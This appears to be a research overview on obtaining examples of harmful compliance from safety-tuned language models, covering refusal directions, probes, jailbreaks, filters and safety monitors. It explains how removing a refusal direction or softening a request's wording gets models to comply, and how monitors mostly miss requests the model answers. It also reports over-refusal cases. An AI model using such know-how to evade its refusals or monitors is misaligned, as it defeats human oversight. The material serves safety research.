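# Obtaining examples of harmful compliance from safety-tuned language models for research

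## What harmful compliance is and why researchers collect it

Harmful compliance occurs when a language model gives real help with a harmful request. Developers train their chat models to refuse such requests, and the training works well enough that ordinary use turns up few failures. Researchers who study refusal need examples of these failures because an account of how refusal works must also cover the cases where it fails. They therefore produce failures deliberately. They can reword the request, alter the model or take harmful text from another source, but each of these methods changes something about the behaviour they meant to observe.

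### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This task does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The model learns to refuse during safety tuning, further training in which the developer tries to make it answer innocuous requests and decline harmful ones. Some developers train on written examples, including harmful requests followed by a refusal, so that refusing becomes the likely continuation. Others collect pairs of responses to the same request, mark the better one, and adjust the weights to make it more likely.

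Safety training gives a language model a tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than a list of forbidden topics to check. The model generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other text, and a change in wording or context can lead it to answer instead.

Commercial products add further safeguards around the model. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2026), an article on the International AI Safety Report, describes input and output filters that operate alongside refusal training. When a filter blocks a reply, an observer can't tell whether the model itself would have refused. This matters when reading published figures, because some tests are run without the filters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, switched off these outer safeguards for the refusal tests in its September 2026 system card (the technical document that accompanies a release)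 for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is a change to the input that leads a safety-tuned model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat it as a transformation *τ* that turns a base request *P* into an altered request *τ(P)*. The model *L* responds to *τ(P)*, and a judge *J* scores the response 1 if it meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases, or another language model. It scores the response against *P*, so a fluent reply that doesn't help with the original request counts as a failure.

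With a single attempt at each of *n* requests, the attack success rate is the average of those scores:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\, P_i\big)$$

The success rate is simple to calculate but easy to misread. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 0.65 where an older one scores 0.40. The new method succeeded more often in that experiment, but it may not be the better method, because the rate also depends on the requests, the judge, the model's settings and the number of tries each attack receives. The rate also doesn't measure how many examples are usable. A lenient judge will credit replies that a careful reader would reject, so the yield, the share of attempts that pass a careful reader's check, can be much lower.

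Jailbreaks are one form of what researchers call elicitation, which is any procedure intended to bring out a behaviour that a model seldom shows by default. Some elicitation methods change the model's internals instead of the request.

### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers (a vector) that every layer updates. This state also takes in information from earlier tokens, so the vectors at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole request. Chat models add a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the reply should begin. Researchers often read the hidden states at these tokens, just before the model generates the first word of its reply.

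A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict a label, such as whether a request was harmful. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear probes in 2016 to study the intermediate layers of neural networks. If a probe accurately labels requests it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information about the label in a form that a simple classifier can read, but the model might not use that information to generate its response.

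There is an even simpler way to look for a label. Take two groups of requests, *A* and *B*, and let *h(x)* be the hidden state for request *x* at one chosen layer and token position. Average the hidden states within each group and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The result is a vector that points from the centre of group *B* to the centre of group *A*. If hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for group *A* and (1, 1) for group *B*, the difference would be (2, 0), so the groups would differ only along the first axis. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers often rescale the vector to length one to keep only its direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) does this with a vector computed from 450 harmful and 450 harmless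 prompts.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) distinguishes two uses of such a direction. A researcher can measure how far a new request's hidden state lies along it to learn whether harmfulness can be read from that state. To learn whether the direction causes the model's behaviour, the researcher has to add it to the hidden states, or remove it, and see whether the behaviour changes.

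The subtraction picks up every average difference between the harmful and harmless instructions, including unintended ones. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84 per cent of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones. A direction read at the last token of the instruction might therefore have reflected how the sentences ended as much as harm, and the researchers chose not to use theirs for comparison.

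### The single refusal direction

Much of the current work on refusal goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 128 harmful requests from four public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer and at each of the marker tokens after the request, which gave many candidate directions for each model. To choose one, they tested the candidates on another 32 requests of each type, looking for a direction whose removal stopped refusals, whose addition caused them, and which otherwise disturbed the model little. They did this for 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

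In all 13 models, changing one direction in the hidden states was enough to change whether the model refused. When the researchers erased this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests began to answer them. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, erasing the direction changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 1.5 points, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in every case.

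The same experiments show that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether the evaluation includes the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6 per cent of 159 harmful requests when the prompt was included and 79.9 per cent when it was not. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2 and 74.8 per cent.

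Arditi and colleagues offered their result as an existence proof and wrote that the direction might represent refusal or something like "harm" or "danger". Later studies complicated the finding. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a study of eleven categories of refusal found a separate direction for each. The directions were about equally good at producing refusals and differed mainly in how the model worded them. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) applied a similar design to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found that the reasoning disrupts simple steering of this kind.

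### Four kinds of exchange

The uncertainty about what the direction means comes from the data. A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can accept or refuse it, so there are four combinations. The requests in the table are invented and deliberately mild.

| | The model accepts | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | *Harmful-accepted.* "Write ten glowing reviews of my café by customers who don't exist." The model writes them. | *Harmful-refused.* "Write a letter that looks as if it came from the council, to scare my neighbour into cutting his hedge." The model declines. |
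| **Harmless request** | *Harmless-accepted.* "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" The model explains. | *Harmless-refused.* "What's the best way to kill the weeds in my patio?" The model declines. |

A well-tuned model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues used models that behaved this way, so their comparison was between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. *Beyond a Single Direction* went further and excluded any harmful requests that the model had not refused. In such data, almost all the harmful requests are also the refused ones, so a direction or probe derived from it may track either harmfulness or refusal. Collecting more data from the same two groups cannot show which.

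Harmful-accepted examples can show whether the probe is detecting harmfulness or the decision to answer. Suppose the model agrees to write the fake café reviews. If its hidden state resembles those of the refused harmful requests, the probe is detecting harmfulness. If it resembles those of the candle-wax question, the probe is detecting the decision to answer. Harmless-refused examples can also distinguish the two properties, and work such as *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) has since found that models encode them separately.

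Ordinary use produces very few examples of a model complying with a harmful request. Most people never ask for anything harmful, and the model usually declines when someone does. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided giving harmful help 94.67 per cent of the time through the API and 99.53 per cent of the time on the consumer website. Even the failures include fewer clear examples of compliance than these rates suggest, because Anthropic deliberately grades the tests strictly, and many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged the user but included some practical detail. Wrongful refusals were rarer still in the same tests, at 0 and 0.34 per cent of benign requests, but they are easier to collect and share because users send far more harmless requests, and a wrongly refused question about weeds is safe to store and publish.

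### What the examples are for

The most direct use of these examples is to find out why refusal failed. Arditi and colleagues tried this on one small model, Qwen 1.8B, with an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that defeats refusal when it follows a harmful request. They ran 128 harmful requests three times each: unaltered, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly present in the unaltered and random-suffix runs, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests. Because the random suffix didn't cause this drop, extra text alone can't explain it. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. The researchers acknowledged that testing one suffix on one model provides limited evidence.

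Safety failures can have different causes. Safety-tuned models also refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* concludes that the models' hidden states still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in these languages, but this doesn't lead to refusal. Before trying to repair a model, a developer would want to know whether it has this problem or fails to recognize the harm at all, and more examples of refusal would not show which.

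Developers also need examples to train monitors. In Claude Fable 5.1, a probe on the hidden states screens all traffic for signs of cyber-related use and passes what it flags to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic had described a very similar arrangement for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. To train the classifiers, the company gathered exchanges that violated its rules on cyber misuse, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and added attacks generated by automated testers. Harmless examples matter as much for testing a classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that after retraining a biology classifier, the company verified that the classifier still reacted to harmful content and that it now let more benign requests through.

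Researchers who build defences into the model itself encounter the shortage of harmful responses early in their work. *HARC* (2026), a method for tying a model's refusals more closely to its representation of harm, required measurements on harmful responses as well as harmful requests. The unmodified model would not write harmful responses, so the researchers removed its refusal direction to obtain them. They then had to argue that the measurements reflected the responses rather than the removal. A finished defence also has to be tested against attacks that worked on the model without it, because blocking only requests the model would have refused anyway adds no protection.

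Collecting harmful compliance for research differs from testing whether a product can be broken, although the two activities share many techniques. One success may be enough to show that a product can be broken. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a jailbreak technique had prompted the United States government to impose export controls on Anthropic's models, and that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. The scale does not measure whether the jailbreak is typical of the ways refusal fails, and it does not need to for the company's purpose.

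A researcher who wants to compare groups of hidden states needs many examples of harmful compliance across different subjects, along with similar requests that the model refused and a record of unsuccessful attempts. Product testing rarely produces such a collection. For example, Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours testing Claude Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The testers reported 11 possible breaks, all within four tasks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that all 11 relied on requests its policy allows. One consisted of finding and patching a flaw, and in the other ten the testers had split the task into pieces that were each defensive or educational.

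## Choosing which examples a study needs

To separate harmfulness from refusal, a study needs requests where the two don't coincide, either harmful requests that the model complied with or harmless ones that it refused. The number and kind of requests needed depend on the research question.

### What a few disagreements make measurable

The table describes two invented studies of 200 requests each. In study A the model refuses every harmful request and accepts every harmless one. In study B it accepts 10 of the 100 harmful requests and refuses 10 of the 100 harmless ones. The last column gives each group's average hidden state, simplified to two numbers.

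| Group | Study A | Study B | Average hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-refused | 100 | 90 | (3, 4) |
| Harmful-accepted | 0 | 10 | (3, 1) |
| Harmless-refused | 0 | 10 | (1, 4) |
| Harmless-accepted | 100 | 90 | (1, 1) |

In study A, the difference between harmful-refused and harmless-accepted requests is (2, 3). The data fit three explanations: harm raises the first number and refusal the second, the reverse, or each raises both. Study B can separate the two effects because it includes harmful-accepted requests. These differ from the harmless-accepted requests in harm but not in behaviour, so harm accounts for the difference of (2, 0) between those groups. Refusal accounts for the remaining (0, 3), since the harmful-accepted and harmful-refused requests are equally harmful and differ only in behaviour.

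More generally, let *H* be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let *R* be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it accepted. If harm shifts the average hidden state by **a** and refusal shifts it by **b**, then

$$\bar{h}(H,R) = \mu + H\,\mathbf{a} + R\,\mathbf{b}$$

where *μ* is the average for harmless-accepted requests. Study A reveals only the sum **a** + **b**. A third group is enough to separate the two, and harmless-refused requests would serve as well as harmful-accepted ones. With three groups, though, the researcher has to assume that the two effects simply add. All four groups together allow a check, because refusal should then shift harmful and harmless requests by the same amount. In the example it shifts both by (0, 3).

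Pooling the disagreements with the other examples wastes most of their value. If the researcher in study B subtracts the average of all 100 harmless requests from the average of all 100 harmful ones, the result is (2, 2.4), which still contains most of the effect of refusal. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a probe that detects only refusal would label 180 of the 200 requests (90 per cent) correctly for harm while getting all 20 disagreements wrong. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for each group.

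The confound also affects how researchers name directions. The "refusal direction" in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, as in the work of Arditi and colleagues, is the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Other researchers have taken the same difference at a different token and called the result a harmfulness direction.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

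In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used all four groups to test whether the two names refer to different things. Their requests contained no jailbreaks. They read the hidden states at the instruction token, which is the last token of the user's instruction, and at the template token, which is the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that open the model's reply. The model has processed the full request by both positions. The researchers had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms between the two positions.

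*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless requests at each position, then checked which average was closer to the harmful requests the model accepted and the harmless requests it refused. At the instruction token, accepted harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones, so the hidden states grouped by harm. At the template token, they grouped by whether the model refused. The paper also covers neighbouring tokens, but only the instruction token grouped both accepted harmful and refused harmless requests by harm in every model.

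The researchers noted that a model might accept a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless. The hidden state at the template token could then still represent harm, only wrongly, and the clusters would look the same. To test this, they intervened on the hidden states. They used the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the instruction token as a harmfulness direction, and computed a refusal direction at the template token. In Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which means they were nearly perpendicular. But adding either one to harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions had different effects.

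Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem with a "reply inversion task". They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model therefore has to use an affirmative word when it recognises harm, and a word that resembles a refusal when it judges the request safe. For a request about baking a cake, the unmodified model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the unmodified model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

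The bomb request is more informative than the cake request. "No" is the right answer for the cake anyway, so an unchanged answer could mean that the refusal direction had no effect. With the bomb, the refusal direction changed the answer, and in the opposite way to how greater perceived harm would change it.

One reader of the authors' online summary objected to the word "refusal" here. The experiment counted "No" as a refusal, but a model that says "No" has answered the question, whereas a model that truly refuses would decline to answer it. On this view, the test might even undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. The authors replied that the name mainly describes the direction's function, which is to make the model produce whatever words convey refusal in the context. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, the steered model would sometimes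 decline and sometimes still say something like "No". The two directions still differ if this is right, but a direction that favours refusal-like words does not necessarily represent a decision to withhold help.

Tests of this kind also need to check whether adding a direction to the hidden states produces the intended behaviour or its opposite. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that even a direction that separates two groups very well can produce the opposite behaviour.

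Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and the harmfulness reading at the instruction token barely changed. According to their project page, the refusal reading barely changed either, even though the models' behaviour had reversed. If so, a reading that tracks a model's decisions before fine-tuning may stop tracking them afterwards, and a harmful-accepted example from a fine-tuned model can't simply replace one from the original. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did, which is a reason to collect harmful-accepted examples from several categories.

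### How the harmful-accepted group came about

Part of Zhao and colleagues' clustering result is in doubt because of how they labelled harmful requests as accepted. For the analysis at the instruction token, they labelled requests by how the model behaved when run without the template markers. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this procedure on 18 models and had another language model judge the replies. Without the markers, the models refused less but did not comply more. They mostly became incoherent, and a garbled reply with no refusal phrase is mistaken for an acceptance.

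In Llama-3-8B, removing the markers increased the harmful-accepted group from 39 requests to 226, but the share that were genuine compliance fell from 88 to 10 per cent. The larger group therefore contained fewer genuine examples, roughly 23 compared with 34.

The markers come after the instruction, so the hidden state at the instruction token is the same with or without them. If the model would refuse most of the "accepted" requests in normal use, it is unsurprising that their hidden states resembled those of other refused harmful requests. The original clustering at that position is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, but the conclusion doesn't rest on it alone, because Mishra and colleagues ran a different test with the markers in place.

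They used disagreements between models instead of disagreements between a model and a harm label. Take two models, *A* and *B*, and keep only the requests that one refused and the other answered. Let *π<sub>AB</sub>* be the probability that a score computed from *A*'s hidden states ranks a request that *A* refused above one that *A* answered. If the scores from both models reflect only the request, they rank the requests the same way. Since every request that *A* refused is one that *B* answered, any success in predicting *A*'s refusals is then an equal failure in predicting *B*'s, and the statistic

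$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

comes out at zero. It is positive when each model's score follows that model's own decisions. For a score of the kind Zhao and colleagues proposed, the median was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. The probability that a model's reply would begin with a refusal word, which is about as direct a measure of the decision as one can get, reached 0.45. So the separation between the two positions holds up across the models that Mishra and colleagues compared, although a tendency to refuse that all the models share would escape this test.

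For example, one harmless prompt asked for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered, but the score at its instruction token wrongly flagged the prompt as harmful because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused, and the score flagged the prompt only at the template token, matching the model's mistaken refusal.

### Testing monitors on requests the model answers

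Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, called Latent Guard, from their harmfulness reading. It compares a request's hidden states with the average for harmful requests, *μ*<sup>+</sup>, and the average for harmless ones, *μ*<sup>−</sup>:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^{-}\big)\Big]$$

Here *L* is the number of layers Latent Guard reads. A positive score means the request lies closer to the harmful average, and Latent Guard flags it. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75 per cent correctly, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests.

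A monitor adds no protection on requests that the model would refuse anyway. Yet developers usually judge monitors by recall, the share of harmful requests flagged, on test sets made up mostly of requests that the model refuses. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured recall separately on the requests that a model answered and those it refused.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared each in three wordings with the same aim: an indirect version that implied it, a direct one that stated it, and a blunt one that stated it without softening. Two language models checked that the aim stayed the same, and human annotators confirmed this on a sample. Karne sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 when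 the wording was blunt, 71 when direct and 340 when indirect.

An indirect request might be milder than the original, so answering it might not be a failure. Karne therefore had the answers graded against the original request. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Two automatic graders agreed that it gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of these.

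Karne tested four text classifiers and three monitors that read the model's hidden states, including a reimplementation of Latent Guard. Each used a threshold at which it flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows recall on the indirect versions, of which the model refused 307 and answered 340.

| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
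| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that mattered. This was also true for the other two wordings, although the results for the blunt wording are imprecise because they come from only 12 answered requests. Combining monitors hardly helped because they tended to miss the same requests.

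The usual test conceals this because overall recall is a weighted average. If the model refuses a share *s* of the harmful requests,

$$\text{recall} = s \cdot \text{recall}_{\text{refused}} + (1-s)\cdot \text{recall}_{\text{answered}}$$

With blunt wording, the model refused 635 of the 647 requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95 per cent of those and half of the 12 the model answered, for an overall recall of 94 per cent. Recall would still have been 93 per cent if it had missed all 12. The blunt wording also made the refused requests easier to flag, which further inflated the overall recall.

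### Wording as a third variable

Karne traced the gap to how explicit the requests were. The target model's harmfulness reading, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless prompt, stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 for answered requests at all three levels of explicitness. For refused requests, it rose from 3.1 to 4.9 as the wording became blunter. Latent Guard's threshold corresponded to 2.1, so it separated answered requests from refused ones fairly well but distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones poorly.

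An intervention on Qwen3Guard supported the same conclusion. Karne computed the average change in the classifier's hidden states from indirect to blunt versions of a request, then added that change while the classifier read indirect requests that the target model had answered. The text stayed the same, but the share flagged rose from 26 to 100 per cent. When Karne computed the change from harmless requests alone, the share still reached 96 per cent. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The experiment covered only one classifier and one type of intervention, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the classifier was mainly detecting intent.

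A study of harmful compliance therefore needs its four groups to match in style. Suppose a researcher collects harmful-accepted examples by softening requests and takes harmful-refused ones from a blunt public test set. A probe could then separate the two groups by their wording rather than by the model's decision.

Karne's retraining of Qwen3Guard shows how quickly a classifier picks up such a shortcut. After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98 per cent of held-out indirect requests that the model answered, up from 24 per cent. But it also flagged 16 per cent of harmless requests in indirect wording, because all the training examples in that style were labelled "unsafe". Including harmless requests in the same three wordings cut these false alarms to 1.1 per cent, with recall still at 89 per cent. Another version was trained on the harmful requests in their original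 wording, plus 1,350 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Recall fell to 4 per cent because the classifier now treated indirectness as a sign of safety.

### Counting false alarms

Recall on answered requests also ignores false positives, and any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more of everything. To account for this, Mishra and colleagues treated the model's own refusals as a monitor. They counted how many harmless prompts each model refused, set every other monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts, and compared how many harmful prompts each one caught. At best, the monitor flags most of what the model refuses, so it can only catch more harmful requests than the refusals do by flagging some that the model answered.

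They applied this to 15 models and 38 ways of reading hidden states, using 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked suspicious. The median model refused 32 per cent of the harmful requests and 4.5 per cent of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 23 per cent of the harmful requests at the instruction token, and it caught fewer than refusal did in 13 of the 15 models. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 24 per cent without using hidden states.

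The same Latent Guard formula, applied at the template token, caught 44 per cent, but at that position it follows the model's decision on whether to refuse. It does better than the refusal label because it also registers near-refusals, such as replies that hedge or leave out the harmful part, and a yes-or-no label discards these. When the researchers trained linear probes at the template token on more examples labelled for harm, the probes went from catching 8 points more than the refusal label to catching 2.5 points fewer. More labels should have helped if the template token held a judgement of harm independent of the decision to refuse.

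Mishra and colleagues labelled a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a list of stock phrases. When they audited 135 of the replies that counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of their "answered" group is therefore not harmful compliance, which weakens their results. Karne has better evidence on requests that models actually answered, but Mishra and colleagues' results cover many more models.

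### Where the three studies disagree

All three studies are consistent with the instruction token carrying information about the request that is partly separate from the model's decision. They differ on how much of that information remains when the model complies. Zhao and colleagues reported that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness reading stays high. Karne found that softer wording lowers both, and *HARC* also describes jailbreaks that suppress the two directions together.

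Some of this disagreement is due to how thresholds are set. Mishra and colleagues could reproduce the earlier finding when they set the threshold on plain harmless prompts. With that threshold, a probe at the instruction token flagged 79 per cent of the jailbreak-style harmful requests that the models had answered, but also 35 per cent of the reworded harmless requests. The harmfulness reading for a jailbreak can therefore stay above that of an ordinary prompt and still be useless for telling harmful requests from harmless ones written in the same style.

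The monitors' ranking also differs between studies. Latent Guard beat Llama Guard 3 on persuasion in the original test, and in Karne's test it caught 24 per cent of the answered indirect requests, while Llama Guard 3 caught 4 per cent. Mishra and colleagues found the opposite ranking in every model, with Llama Guard 3 catching about 40 per cent of harmful requests and Latent Guard 23 per cent. Their harmless prompts included jailbreak-style and alarming ones, whereas Karne set thresholds on ordinary conversations. The harmful requests differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but the choice of harmless examples deserves as much care as the choice of harmful ones.

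Karne's explanation for why monitors and models fail together is that both respond to how harmful the wording looks. Mishra and colleagues accept this for the instruction token only. They attribute the shared failures at the template token to the monitor reading the model's decision itself. Better-balanced wording might repair the first kind of monitor, but a monitor that copies the model's decision will miss any harmful request the model is fully willing to answer.

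### Matching the question to the groups

To attribute a difference to one property, a researcher should compare groups that differ in that property but not in the other, and match their wording and subject as closely as possible. The common research questions therefore have the following requirements.

| Research question | Groups required |
|---|---|
| Does changing a direction switch refusal on or off? | Harmful-refused and harmless-accepted |
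| Do hidden states represent harm apart from the decision? | Harmful-accepted against harmless-accepted, and harmful-refused against harmless-refused |
| Do they represent the decision apart from harm? | Harmful-accepted against harmful-refused, and harmless-accepted against harmless-refused |
| Why does a model refuse harmless requests? | Harmless-refused against harmless-accepted and harmful-refused |
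| Why does a jailbreak work? | The same harmful requests unaltered and refused, altered and accepted, and altered but still refused, plus harmless requests with the same alteration |
| Does a monitor catch what refusal misses? | Harmful-accepted for recall, and both harmless groups for false alarms |

Research on steering or over-refusal does not need harmful-accepted examples. A study that only needs to separate two directions can use harmless-refused examples instead, if the researchers assume that the effects add. Harmful-accepted examples are essential for studying jailbreaks or monitors, and they have to come from the model under study, since each pair of models that Mishra and colleagues tested disagreed on 115 to 317 requests.

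## Why safety-tuned models yield few examples

Current models supply few harmful-accepted examples, partly because they are trained to refuse. Many also reason about a request before they answer, and companies add filters to their products. Determined attackers still get through, but successes that all rely on the same trick are of little use for research. Researchers can rarely tell from published success rates how many usable examples to expect.

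### Refusal training and the opening words

The written refusals used in safety tuning tend to combine a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026) drew this distinction in *Refuse without Refusal* and found both parts in most replies in the public dataset they used. A model needs few of these examples to learn to refuse. Kim and Kim trained models with no previous safety tuning on 1,024 everyday instructions and only 256 safety examples, after which Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused nearly every direct request in two standard collections of harmful requests.

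The opening words of a reply strongly affect the rest because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. After "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is far more likely than a set of instructions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. Such refusals are reliable in ordinary use but easily broken when something disturbs the opening. At least one recent model still has this weakness. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refuses almost all direct harmful requests but rarely does so when someone else has written the start of its answer.

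Models may not need the stock phrase to be safe. Kim and Kim also trained versions on rationales alone, and these resisted a set of jailbreak tests about as well as versions trained on the full replies, while wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests. On one collection of harmless questions with alarming wording, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 per cent when its training replies opened with the stock phrase, 60 per cent when they closed with it and 71 per cent when they left it out. Kim and Kim concluded that the phrase encourages models to react to superficial cues. Their experiment doesn't contradict Qi's point, though, because a reply that begins by calling the request illegal also moves away from compliance in its first sentence.

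### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a large jailbreak test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, states that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak. The model has more room to notice a manipulative framing, and a monitor has more text to inspect. The report gives this claim as the reason for testing models near their most robust setting, not as a finding of the test.

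Some developers train for this directly. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", for example, teaches a model to reason about its safety rules before it acts. General capability doesn't seem to be enough to make a model resist attacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance in a public attack contest. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The report attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

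Reasoning also makes the examples that researchers do obtain harder to use. When a model answers directly, the hidden state just before the reply is a natural place to look for the decision about whether to comply. In a reasoning model, that decision may have formed hundreds of tokens earlier, so researchers can't simply add the hidden state before its reply to a dataset from models that answer directly.

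### Filters around the model

The best-defended products have classifiers that screen the user's request, the model's reasoning or the finished reply. Anthropic introduced such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of work on these layers.

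For an interpretability researcher, a blocked request is missing data. If a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, there is no hidden state or decision to examine. A filter on the output hides the model's decision from the researcher. Because this filter reacts to harmful content, the replies it withholds are likely to be the ones in which the model complied, which are the examples the researcher wants. A researcher who sees only an error message and labels it harmful-refused may therefore be recording compliance as refusal.

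Suppose a researcher sends 100 harmful requests to a product. A filter blocks 60, and the model refuses 36 of the other 40 and answers 4. The product's compliance rate is 4 per cent, but the model's own rate could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if it would have refused all 60 blocked requests, to 64 per cent, if it would have answered them all. Karne found that monitors mostly catch what a model already refuses, which suggests a rate near the lower end if the filter screens requests, though a higher rate is more plausible if it screens replies.

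On Scale Labs' public leaderboards, a blocked harmful prompt gets a harm score of zero, and a blocked harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal. The zero describes what the user received, but it doesn't measure the model's own behaviour. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the biotechnology company LatchBio acknowledges a similar problem. It tested commercial models through their APIs and couldn't separate the classifiers' performance from that of the other safeguards. Separating them usually takes the developer's help. When the biosecurity group SecureBio assessed two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the API's biological content filter was off throughout.

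Filters also change over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. A success rate measured in July could differ from one measured in September for this reason alone.

### Why universal jailbreaks don't end the shortage

Examples are scarce even though security testers keep reporting that every system can be broken. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of malicious requests) in every system it has tested. But FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

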